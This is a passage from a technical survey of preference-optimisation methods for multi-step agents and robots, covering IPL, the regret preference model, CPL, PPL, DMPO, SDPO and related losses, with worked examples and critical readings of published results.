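The bracketed terms cancel only if the soft value changes by the same amount in both segments, as it does for complete trajectories that start in the same state.

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf and earns a reward only when the cup is on the shelf. If the cup starts on the table, a firm grip leads to a state with soft value 3 and a clumsy push leads to one with soft value 1. If the cup starts near the shelf, a steady lift leads to a state with soft value 6 and a wobble leads to one with soft value 4. The reference policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both starting states, and β = 1. The soft value of the starting state is then 2.434 at the table and 5.434 near the shelf. The grip and the lift each have a log-ratio of 0.566, and the push and the wobble each have a log-ratio of −1.434, so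 the optimal policy chooses the better action with probability 0.881 in both starting states.

If each clip shows one of these actions, no clip contains reward, so annotators who follow the partial-return model are indifferent between all four clips. Without the value terms, the summed loss can match these labels only by giving every action the same score, which leaves the policy at 0.5. With the value terms, the grip's total is 0.566 + 2.434 − 3 = 0 and the other three totals are also zero, so the labels agree with the optimal policy.

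### Keeping the value terms

One remedy is to learn the values along with the policy. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the action value Q(s, a), which is the reward for an action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Rearranging this definition gives the reward:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q, so a separate reward model is unnecessary. Inverse preference learning (IPL) puts r_Q into the partial-return model and trains Q on the comparisons:

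L(Q) = −E[ log σ( Σ_w r_Q − Σ_l r_Q ) ] + λ E[ r_Q² ].

Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts Q so that the implied rewards match the labels, and the other updates V to agree with the new Q, through the soft Bellman equation if there is a KL penalty. The V update can also use recordings that nobody has labelled. The policy then comes from the relation β log(π/π_ref) = Q − V. Substituting this into r_Q gives

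r_Q(s, a) = β log[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

so the loss contains the value terms that the summed loss omits. Because the formula averages over possible next states, it also accounts for the transition-noise term. An implementation that substitutes the one next state in the recording loses this advantage in a random environment.

The second part of the loss penalises large rewards. Without this penalty, Q could grow without limit, because adding the same constant to every reward shifts Q but doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. Removing the penalty reduced the score on one simulated walking task from 59.9 to 4.9, and on a can-moving task from 57.6 to 13.8.

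Ordinary DPO is a special case. If the episode ends after one action, there is no next state, so r_Q is the log-ratio term plus V(s). If both responses also answer the same prompt, V(s) cancels, and without the reward penalty the loss is the DPO loss.

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight simulated locomotion and manipulation datasets, with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. They built it on implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns from fixed recordings and estimates V by a different rule. The main baseline trained a reward model on the comparisons and then ran IQL. IPL averaged 79.2 across the eight datasets, and this baseline averaged 83.7. A much larger method with a transformer reward model also averaged 79.2.

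Most of IPL's deficit came from one dataset, on which it scored 74.5 and the baseline scored 103.0. IPL's scores varied less between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points compared with 8.2 for the baseline, and it used about 20% fewer parameters. IPL is therefore simpler with little loss of performance, but it still has to learn values as well as a policy. Hejna and Sadigh also note that the implied reward and the policy both change during training, which sometimes makes learning unstable.

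### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The other remedy changes the assumption about how people form preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The partial-return model predicts a preference for the first clip, because only the second contains a penalty. Most people would probably prefer the second, because it shows better driving.

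The regret preference model captures this judgement. The regret of an action is V(s) − Q(s, a), the amount by which it falls short of optimal behaviour from the same state. Regret is therefore the negative of the optimal advantage, and the model assumes that

P(w ≻ l) = σ( Σ_w [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] − Σ_l [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] ).

Knox and colleagues define the values without a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With soft values, which include this penalty, Q − V equals β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, so the summed advantages equal the score S. No value terms remain, whichever states the segments start or end in, and there is no transition-noise term because Q already averages over possible next states.

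Annotators who judge by regret, for example, would prefer the gamble from the previous section to the safe action with probability 0.622, whether or not the gamble won. The summed loss would then recover the optimal policy.

People could also judge a clip by its outcome, counting both the reward and the change in the situation's value. Knox and colleagues suggest this version of regret for cases where annotators respond to outcomes. It removes the values at the ends of the clip but keeps the effect of luck.

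| What people judge a clip by | Equivalent expression without discounting |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | S + V(s_start) − V(s_end) + transition noise |
| Summed reward plus V(s_end) − V(s_start) | S + transition noise |
| Summed optimal advantages | S |

The three rules give the same preferences for complete trajectories that start in the same state in a deterministic environment. They can differ when the segments are only parts of trajectories or the environment is stochastic.

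### How people judged clips

Knox and colleagues tested the partial-return and regret models with people recruited online. Participants watched a delivery van move around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost money, brick roads and roadblocks cost extra, and coins earned a small amount. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50.

Participants first learned these rules by driving the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

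They measured how well each model predicted preferences held out from fitting, using the average negative log-probability of the observed choice. Lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.57 for the choice a person made. Regret was the better predictor but left much of the variation unexplained.

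In a second test, the researchers took pairs with the same difference in summed reward and checked whether preferences still depended on the value terms, V(s_end) − V(s_start). They did, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to analyse. People evidently considered where a clip started and ended, which the partial-return model does not account for.

The researchers also learned reward functions from these preferences and computed the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. The researchers had chosen some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model, so the comparison was not tilted towards regret. Without those clips, the partial-return model's policy did worse than moving at random.

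This is good evidence against the partial-return model for short clips, but it comes from one small game whose rewards the participants had just learned. The van's moves also had predictable results, so the study does not show whether people ignore luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. The regret model requires annotators to recognise good decisions, which is harder in tasks they do not know well.

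### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a training method. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) replaces the optimal advantage with the policy's own log-probability. In its basic form, the underlying objective rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalising departure from a reference, so the optimal advantage is β log π*(a|s). The loss is

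L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β Σ_w γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − β Σ_l γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ) ].

With a finite set of actions and clips of equal length, using log π_θ is the same as using a uniform reference policy, because the reference probabilities cancel. The KL form replaces log π_θ with log[π_θ/π_ref]. Without discounting, it is the trajectory-level DPO loss applied to clips that may start in different states. When each clip has one action and both start in the same state, it is ordinary DPO.

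An optimal advantage must satisfy Σ_a exp(A(s, a)/β) = 1 in every state. A separately trained advantage network may violate this condition unless it is constrained. Training the policy directly avoids the problem because a policy's probabilities sum to one, so β log π_θ is always the optimal advantage for some reward. One such reward is β log π_θ itself, which gives a soft value of zero in every state.

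If annotators follow the regret model and the data cover every possible pair of clips, CPL recovers the optimal policy. The argument is simple when there is no discounting and β = 1. Matching all the preferences makes the exponential of each clip's summed fitted advantages equal to the exponential of its summed true advantages times a constant k. Summing both sides over the final action removes the last step, because the exponentiated advantages in each state sum to one over actions. Repeating this until no steps remain gives k = 1, so the fitted and true advantages must agree for every action.

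Real datasets do not cover every action, so a policy trained with CPL, like one trained with DPO, can put high probability on an action that never appears in the data. In an example from Hejna and colleagues, the data compare only the first two of three actions, and each is preferred equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

CPL therefore multiplies the rejected clip's sum by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

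−log σ( β Σ_w γ^t log π_θ − λβ Σ_l γ^t log π_θ ).

This λ is unrelated to IPL's penalty. Raising the probability of both clips in a pair now lowers the loss. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that stays with the first two actions and 1.43 for the one that prefers the third. The factor λ slightly distorts what the policy learns from the labels, so with only two actions and a true preference of 0.73 for the better one, the fitted probability is 0.75.

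### Results on robot manipulation

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. For each task, they trained a policy to succeed about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes and took clips of 64 steps. They then labelled pairs of clips using regret estimates from an expert model with a 100% success rate. The "dense" data compared every pair among 2,500 clips, and the "sparse" data made 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 clips.

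One baseline first imitated all the clips, then only the preferred ones. P-IQL learned a reward model and then ran IQL. PPO collected another 3.84 million steps from the simulator, which gave it 4 times as much data as CPL on the sparse datasets and 25 times as much on the dense ones.

With sparse data and direct measurements of the scene, CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. With camera images and dense data, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. With images and sparse data, the two were about equal on most tasks. CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL.

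These results show that CPL can learn from clips with different starts when preferences follow the regret model. The labels came from an estimate of regret, so the results don't establish whether human preferences follow that model. Hejna and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 100 or 500 human preferences on each of four locomotion datasets. Because they had so few labels, they first trained a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs.

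| Method | Walker, medium-expert | Walker, medium-replay | Hopper, medium-expert | Hopper, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on the second because one person had labelled that dataset with a rule planned in advance, which may not have followed regret. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. If it is correct, CPL depends heavily on how annotators choose.

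### An assumption about people

The value terms disappear from CPL because it assumes something about how people judge segments, not because the terms cancel algebraically. The KL form of CPL and trajectory-level DPO have the same formula, so it is impossible to tell from the code or the training loss which assumption a developer has made. If annotators judge by summed reward, V(s_start) − V(s_end) still belongs in the formula, and leaving it out biases the policy.

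In the robot arm example, annotators who judge by regret prefer the firm grip at the table to the wobble near the shelf with probability 0.881, and CPL learns the optimal policy. If they judge by summed reward, they are indifferent and CPL learns nothing. Annotators might instead favour whichever clip ends closer to success. They would then prefer the wobble with probability 0.73, because it ends at value 4 and the grip ends at 3. Because these clips contain no reward, a clip's final value equals S + V(s_start), so this preference still depends on the value of the starting state.

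Methods that keep the value terms better tolerate a wrong assumption about how annotators judge clips. If IPL or P-IQL assumes summed reward but the annotators judge by regret, the method learns the optimal advantage as if it were the reward, up to a possible constant. Hejna and colleagues prove that an exact optimal advantage has the same optimal policy as the original reward, so the mistake does no harm in principle. CPL has no similar protection when annotators judge by summed reward. A developer who does not know which assumption is right therefore has a reason to accept the extra work of learning values.

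### The policy behind each clip

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that CPL ignores how the agent in each clip would have continued. The optimal advantage is calculated as if optimal behaviour followed the action, but recordings often come from much weaker policies. An action that would lead to a good result under an optimal policy might lead to a bad one under the policy that took it. If a dataset mixes recordings from several policies without identifying which policy produced each one, the method can wrongly treat differences between the policies as randomness in the environment.

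Their method, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), defines regret as V(s) − Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the action's value if the original policy π continues. Cho and colleagues prove that

Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) = β D(s, a),

where D(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of KL( π ‖ π* ) over the states that π visits after the action. In the form without a reference policy, the negative regret is therefore

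β log π*(a|s) − β D(s, a).

The correction lowers the score of actions from policies that would later depart from optimal behaviour. In training, it moves the new policy towards the one that produced the preferred clip and away from the one that produced the rejected clip.

This is a different assumption about how people judge, but annotators see a clip and usually do not know what its policy would do afterwards. Summing the new regret over a clip can also count the same mistake many times. Suppose a policy acts optimally for nine steps and loses 0.1 on average at the tenth, with no discounting or KL penalty. Its expected return is 0.1 below optimal, and its optimal advantages sum to −0.1 on average. Under PPL's definition, the regret is 0.1 at every step, or 1 in total, because each earlier Q^π already includes the later mistake.

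Calculating D exactly would also require new runs from every state and action in the data. Cho and colleagues approximate D from the next L steps of the same clip by averaging the log-ratio between the original policy and the policy in training. With L = 0, the method reduces to CPL. If the original policy is unknown, they treat it as one that always takes the recorded actions. The correction then only changes the weight of each action, which is 1 for the first action in a clip and up to 2 for later ones.

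Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks. The "single" datasets in the table came from policies with about a 50% success rate, and the "mixed" datasets added recordings from policies with a 20% success rate. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks.

| Method | Single, dense | Single, sparse | Mixed, dense | Mixed, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.4 | 55.4 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
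| P-IQL | 62.7 | 68.7 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| CPL | 50.9 | 51.1 | 34.1 | 40.4 |
| PPL | 68.2 | 71.7 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

PPL had the highest average in every column. It beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset but beat P-IQL in only 14, so the claim that it consistently outperforms other methods is too strong. However, PPL used only about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

The comparison with CPL is hard to interpret because CPL did much worse here than in the original tests. Hejna and colleagues reported that CPL did much better than P-IQL on the bin-picking task with sparse data. In the new tests with sparse data from a single level of policy, CPL succeeded 26.5% of the time on that task and P-IQL 72.4%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may be noisier, because they omitted a step that Hejna and colleagues used to improve the expert's value estimates. All the methods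 used the same labels, but CPL may be more sensitive to noise.

Another test assumed that each policy always took the recorded actions, instead of using the known policies. Performance fell only slightly on the single datasets, so much of the gain there may come from weighting the actions differently. It fell much more on the mixed datasets, which is better evidence that knowing the original policy can help when the recordings vary in quality.

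The objection does not apply to complete language model responses if annotators judge the finished text. Each chosen token fully determines the next state, and no steps remain after the response that another policy could have handled better or worse, so the summed advantages do not depend on which model wrote it. The loss therefore needs no extra term when two responses to the same prompt come from different models. Annotators who compare unfinished responses may still have to guess how each would continue, and their judgement could then depend on which model wrote the text.

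## Trajectories of different length

An agent may finish a task in five steps on one attempt and in fourteen on the next. The summed loss compares two such runs without any correction. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a mistake because the runs' normalising constants cannot cancel. Their method, DMPO, changes the penalty for departing from the reference policy and then corrects for length.

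### One constant for all states

Shi and colleagues start by applying the single-response solution, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, in every state. The partition function is then Z(s), and runs that visit different states collect different values of β log Z(s). DMPO avoids this by penalising differences in the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = [ (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) ] Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π).

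The factor in front makes the shares add up to one. The objective is the average reward under d^π minus β KL( d^π ‖ d^ref ), where d^ref is the reference policy's occupancy measure. If d could be any distribution over state-action pairs, the best one would have the familiar form

d*(s, a) = d^ref(s, a) exp( r(s, a)/β ) / Z,  so  r(s, a) = β log[ d*(s, a)/d^ref(s, a) ] + β log Z.

This Z sums over all states and actions, so it is a single number.

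Shi and colleagues then put the reward into the Bradley–Terry model, using discounted returns. Each step adds a discounted β log Z to the return, so the total over T steps is β log Z × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is 4.1 β log Z for five steps and 7.7 β log Z for fourteen, so a difference of 3.6 β log Z remains when the two runs are compared. Dividing each run's return by its own (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) leaves one β log Z on each side, and the two cancel.

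The occupancy ratios still have to be written in terms of the policy. A language agent's state is the whole transcript, so only one history leads to it. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of the action at step t. The environment's probabilities cancel, and the logarithm of the occupancy ratio at step t is ℓ_0 + ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t. The first action's log-ratio therefore appears at every step of the run, but the last action's appears only once. Collecting the terms gives

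[ (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) ] Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t Σ_{k=0}^{t} ℓ_k = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} φ(t, T) ℓ_t,  with φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^{T−t}) / (1 − γ^T).

The DMPO loss is the summed loss with these weights:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β Σ_{t=0}^{T_w−1} φ(t, T_w) ℓ_t^w − β Σ_{t=0}^{T_l−1} φ(t, T_l) ℓ_t^l ) ].

For γ = 0.9 and T = 4, the weights are 1, 0.709, 0.448 and 0.212. As γ approaches 1, they become 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As γ approaches 0, only the first action counts, and the objective reduces to ordinary DPO on a single decision.

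### Why complete runs need no length correction

The argument for DMPO starts from an incorrect optimal policy, which weights the reference policy by exp(r/β) in each state but omits the soft value of the next state. With that value included, the state-dependent terms telescope in a deterministic environment. Comparing two complete trajectories from the same start then leaves only V(s_0) on each side, which cancels whatever their lengths.

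The two-choice example shows this if we change it so that choosing R ends the episode at once with a utility of 1. The soft values do not change. The one-step run R scores −0.240, and the two-step run LL scores 0.194 + 0.566 = 0.760. The scores differ by 1, and so do the utilities. Discounting does not add a length term either, provided the log-ratios carry the same discount as the rewards. For a four-step run with γ = 0.9, the correct weights would be 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which fall much more slowly than DMPO's.

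### What the dynamics allow

The formula for d* has a separate problem. It can give an occupancy measure that no policy can produce, because the time an agent spends in a state depends on how often its earlier actions lead there. In the original two-choice example, without discounting, every run spends half its steps on the first choice and half on the second. With β = 1, the formula assigns 22% of the time to first choices and 78% to second choices, because the reward comes only at the end. It also has the agent choose L half the time but make 61% of its second choices in L.

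If one adds the missing constraints to the optimisation, each state gets its own multiplier ν(s). For episodes of a fixed length, the reward becomes

r(s, a) = β log[ d*(s, a)/d^ref(s, a) ] + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)] + constant,

so the state-dependent terms that the single Z was meant to replace are back.

Shi and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that each new state contains the previous one, which restricts the possible transitions and may make d* unattainable. They call DMPO a good approximation, and exact in many cases, but do not specify which cases.

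One such case is a deterministic environment in which all runs have the same length. When each state has only one possible history, the occupancy penalty equals the expected sum of φ(t, T) ℓ_t, which is the usual penalty with more weight on early actions. The weight depends only on the step number, which can be read from the transcript, so soft values calculated for this changing penalty still telescope. The DMPO loss is then exact for its own objective, although not for the reason given in its derivation. When lengths differ, φ(t, T) also depends on the number of steps remaining, which the current state does not determine. The argument therefore fails in the case for which Shi and colleagues introduced the normalisation.

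The same calculation weakens their other reason for penalising occupancy, which is compounding errors. An agent that makes one mistake enters states missing from the expert data and then makes more. In imitation learning, matching the expert's occupancy can encourage an agent to return to the expert's path. But a language agent's transcript records every mistake, so once the agent leaves the expert's path, it never reaches one of the expert's states again. In practice it can recover by treating similar transcripts alike, but it can also do this when trained with the summed loss.

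### What normalising by length changes

Normalisation amounts to assuming that annotators judge a run by its average reward per step, with later steps discounted, instead of its total. Suppose γ is close to 1 and the only reward comes at the end. A complete success worth 1 after fourteen steps averages 0.07, while a partial success worth 0.5 after five steps averages 0.10. The normalised model predicts a preference for the partial success, but in a dataset labelled by final reward, the complete success is preferred.

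Actions that both runs share no longer cancel either. Suppose two runs start with the same two actions, but the preferred run ends after five steps and the rejected run after fourteen. With γ = 0.9, the second action has weight 0.76 in the preferred run and 0.87 in the rejected one, so training lowers its probability. If the longer run had been preferred, training would have raised it. In either case, the label contains no information about an action that both runs took.

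DMPO's score also depends on trajectory length. Its weights add up to 2.8 over five steps and 5.8 over fourteen, so a longer trajectory still has more influence if its log-ratios are of similar size.

Developers also normalise single responses, usually with a plain average over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, divides each response's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens and sets β = 5, so the effective coefficient per token is 0.1 in a 50-token response and 0.01 in a 500-token response. Its stated reason is that the gap in summed scores partly reflects length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) gives a similar reason and describes the averaged loss as producing more concise responses and steadier training. These benefits are practical, but the single-response derivation does not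 require the division, because β log Z(x) cancels at any length.

Averaging does not stop the policy from suppressing rejected text. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined the averaged loss with a supervised term that keeps the preferred responses probable. Relative to the reference policy, the probability of rejected text fell by a factor of about 1.2 million per token, while the probability of preferred text hardly changed.

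### Results on agent tasks

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, the environments used for ETO. They used expert runs as the preferred trajectories and the fine-tuned model's runs as the rejected ones. The model often repeated actions or generated meaningless text. The "noisy" setting used these faulty runs as the rejected trajectories, while the "clean" setting used only the model's other runs. The table gives average rewards in the noisy setting over three random seeds.

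| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average gain was about 0.006. Its largest change was a loss of 0.041 on seen ALFWorld tasks. That test set has 140 pass-or-fail tasks, so sampling error is about as large as this loss.

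In the clean setting, Llama-2 scored 0.701 on WebShop with DMPO and 0.698 with ETO. On ScienceWorld, it scored 0.724 on seen tasks and 0.617 on unseen tasks with DMPO, against 0.685 and 0.611 with ETO. However, Song and colleagues originally reported 0.738 and 0.650 for ETO with the same base model, both higher than DMPO's scores. The supervised baselines also differ between the two papers, so DMPO's advantage may depend on how each group trained its starting model.

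The difference was clearer when Shi and colleagues divided the noisy ScienceWorld pairs into three equal groups by the length of the rejected run. The DPO-trained agent got rapidly worse as the rejected runs grew longer, while the DMPO-trained agent stayed about the same. They credit length normalisation, but DMPO also gives late steps less weight, and the test does not separate the two effects. Their experiments with γ on WebShop suggest that the weights are responsible, because smaller values worked best with noisy runs and larger values with clean ones. At γ = 0.5, the last action of a four-step run has a weight of only 0.07, so noisy actions at the end of a failed run hardly affect training.

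Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DMPO in *LiteCoder-Terminal* to further train a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter agent that carries out tasks through a command line. They ran the agent twice in each of 602 synthetic environments and trained on the pairs in which one run passed a larger share of the automatic checks. DMPO improved the agent on two benchmarks of terminal tasks. They cite the usual argument that standard DPO treats a run as a single decision, but an improvement over the fine-tuned agent does not show that DMPO's weights are better than equal ones.

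### Equal segments after an error

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) argues that DMPO's normalisation is a heuristic without a rigorous proof, and that DMPO counts the discount twice, in the occupancy measure and in the preference model. The second criticism is weaker, because the discount in the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio d^π/d^ref. The remaining discount expresses an assumption about how people value later rewards.

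Segment-level direct preference optimisation (SDPO) trains on stretches of conversation with equal numbers of turns, so any constant per turn cancels without normalisation. It was applied to SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two agents with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete. GPT-4o rates how far each agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and the effect on the relationship, from −5 to 5.

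SDPO builds its pairs from conversations with a goal rating below 7:

1. GPT-4o identifies a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
2. The agent restarts from the history before that turn and completes the conversation five times.
3. SDPO keeps the best of the five if it improves on the original, giving priority to the goal rating.
4. GPT-4o selects the segment of the better conversation that accounts for the improvement, starting at the first turn that differs.
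5. SDPO takes a segment of the same length from the original conversation.

This produced 1,019 pairs, of which 89% had three turns per segment. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs by hand. On average, they judged GPT-4o's choice of error correct in 27 cases, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in 2.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column averages the goal and relationship ratings over three conversation partners: a copy of the agent, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

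| Method | Goal, with itself | Relationship, with itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, with GPT-4o | Average of six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 | 5.16 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 | 5.34 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 | 5.45 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 | 2.98 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 |

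ETO and DMPO used the same training conversations and scored almost the same, which is good evidence that DMPO's weights made little difference here. Their scores were also close when Mistral was the base model. SDPO scored highest with both base models, but each figure comes from a single test, and GPT-4o helped build the training data and also judged the results.

SDPO's success does not confirm its theory. The derivation still uses DMPO's formula for d* with a single Z. Substituting the occupancy ratios for a three-turn segment would give the turns weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the SDPO loss weights them equally. Because the two segments share a history, V(s_start) cancels at any length. The conversation continues after each segment, so V(s_end) can remain even if the segments are the same length. SDPO's labels may reduce this problem because they come from complete conversations, and a segment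 that leaves the agent in a good position is more likely to win.

SDPO's data collection is a better explanation. Restarting just before the error removes earlier turns that did not cause it. It also reduces the effect of luck, since the conversation partner has fewer chances to behave differently. Conversations sampled from the beginning received higher ratings than those restarted at the error, but the agents trained on them did worse.

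Ma and colleagues support the equal-length rule with a test of fixed segment lengths. In conversations between copies of the agent, the goal rating was 8.40 with three turns on each side and 8.34 with five. It fell to 7.77 with one rejected turn and three preferred turns. Training collapsed with three rejected turns and one preferred turn, and also with five rejected and three preferred. They attribute this to the uncancelled Z. However, using all the turns after the error, with no control over length, gave 8.19. The collapse more likely occurred because the rejected side was longer in every pair, so the policy could reduce the loss by making its replies less probable in general. This does not work when either side can be longer.

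### Tool dialogues and phone tasks

In some datasets, length is closely tied to the label. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to ask for missing details before calling a tool, and to decline when no suitable tool exists. When details were missing, preferred dialogues averaged 4.1 turns and rejected ones 2.8, because the rejected assistant skipped the questions. For requests the assistant should decline, preferred dialogues had one turn and rejected ones averaged 2.3.

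Jung and colleagues argue that the longer trajectory in a preference pair tends to get a larger score. Every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so extra turns add nothing at first, but they give the policy more ways to widen the gap between the two scores later. DiaTool-DPO therefore divides DMPO's weights by their sum, which makes each trajectory's score a weighted average. Its version of φ omits the factor γ^t, so the weights fall more slowly than DMPO's. It also subtracts a fixed margin ρ from the gap between the scores.

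They tested each change with Llama-3-8B on a Korean benchmark. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Asking for missing details | Declining unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| Summed loss | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| DMPO weights | 0.778 | 0.870 |
| DMPO weights divided by their sum | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| DMPO weights with margin | 0.778 | 0.913 |
| Full DiaTool-DPO | 0.917 | 0.913 |

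About half of the improvement in declining requests, and more than half of the improvement in asking for details, came without the margin or the division. DMPO's weights did not help by themselves. Jung and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmark supplies the correct history before each turn, so early mistakes cannot accumulate. The scores are consistent with a test of only 36 questions about missing details and 23 requests that should be declined. If so, the smallest differences amount to a single answer. All the results come from one run.

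Pairing runs step by step creates a different problem with length. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, compared ways of doing the same phone task for users who care more or less about privacy. A cautious run may include extra steps, such as refusing a permission or logging out. Their method pairs the steps of the two runs and fills gaps in the shorter one with a "no action" placeholder. It ignores any step where the preferred run has a placeholder, and gives more weight to steps that matter for privacy. The weighting raised a score for compliance with the user's preferences from 31.9 to 38.9, and ignoring placeholders raised it to 46.2. The summed loss would not need placeholders, because it never matches individual steps.

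### Trimmed runs for web agents

*When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines averaging with much shorter runs. A 3-billion-parameter student attempts a stream of web tasks. When it fails, GPT-4o may attempt the same task, and a successful attempt becomes the preferred trajectory. The method keeps at most three or four turns from each model's run, depending on the benchmark. It selects the GPT-4o actions to which the student assigns the lowest probability, and the student's own actions to which the student assigns the highest. The score is the average log-ratio of the selected turns.

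The full method also skips requests to the teacher when the teacher has failed similar tasks before. With the DPO loss, it cut training computation from 16.7 × 10¹⁵ to 8.5 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations on MiniWoB, a set of short web tasks, and from 60.3 × 10¹⁵ to 20.4 × 10¹⁵ on the longer TimeWarp tasks. First-attempt successes rose from 37.5 to 40.5 out of 125 on MiniWoB and fell from 41 to 39 out of 150 on TimeWarp. With SimPO, they fell by 4 on each benchmark.

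Trimming greatly reduces computation, but it breaks the telescoping that justifies the trajectory loss. The selected turns may come from separate parts of a run, so the soft values on either side of each gap remain, and averaging the log-ratios does not remove them. Zhang and colleagues did not compare averaged scores with summed ones, so their results support selective training as a way to reduce computation but do not show whether dividing by length helped.

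## Credit for single steps

Choosing which turns of a run to train on requires judging which actions affected the outcome, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A preference label on two complete runs does not directly identify these actions, because it applies to every action in both runs. In theory, the trajectory loss still solves the problem, because each log-ratio of the optimal policy equals the action's advantage divided by β. In practice, the result depends on which comparisons the data contain.

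### How little one label determines

A comparison constrains only one number, the gap between two trajectory scores. If each trajectory has twenty actions, forty log-ratios contribute to that gap, and very different sets of values can produce the same gap.

Suppose the dataset in the two-choice example compares only LL (utility 2) with RR (utility 1), many times. Annotators prefer LL with probability 0.73, which requires a score gap of 1. All three policies below produce that gap.

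| Policy | L first | L after a first L | R after a first R | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to the first choice | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All credit to the second choice | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| Optimal policy | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.46 |

The policy in the top row does no better than the reference policy, because choosing L first helps only if the agent then chooses L again. All three have the same training loss, so a developer could not use it to tell them apart.

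Comparisons among all four paths would rule out every policy except the optimal one. But a language agent's transcripts almost never repeat, so its data cannot be used to compare actions within each state. Training has to assign credit by generalising between similar transcripts. If malformed dates appear in many rejected runs and few preferred ones, training will lower their probability everywhere. It will also raise the probability of a harmless habit that happens to accompany success.

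### Identifying a policy and identifying a reward

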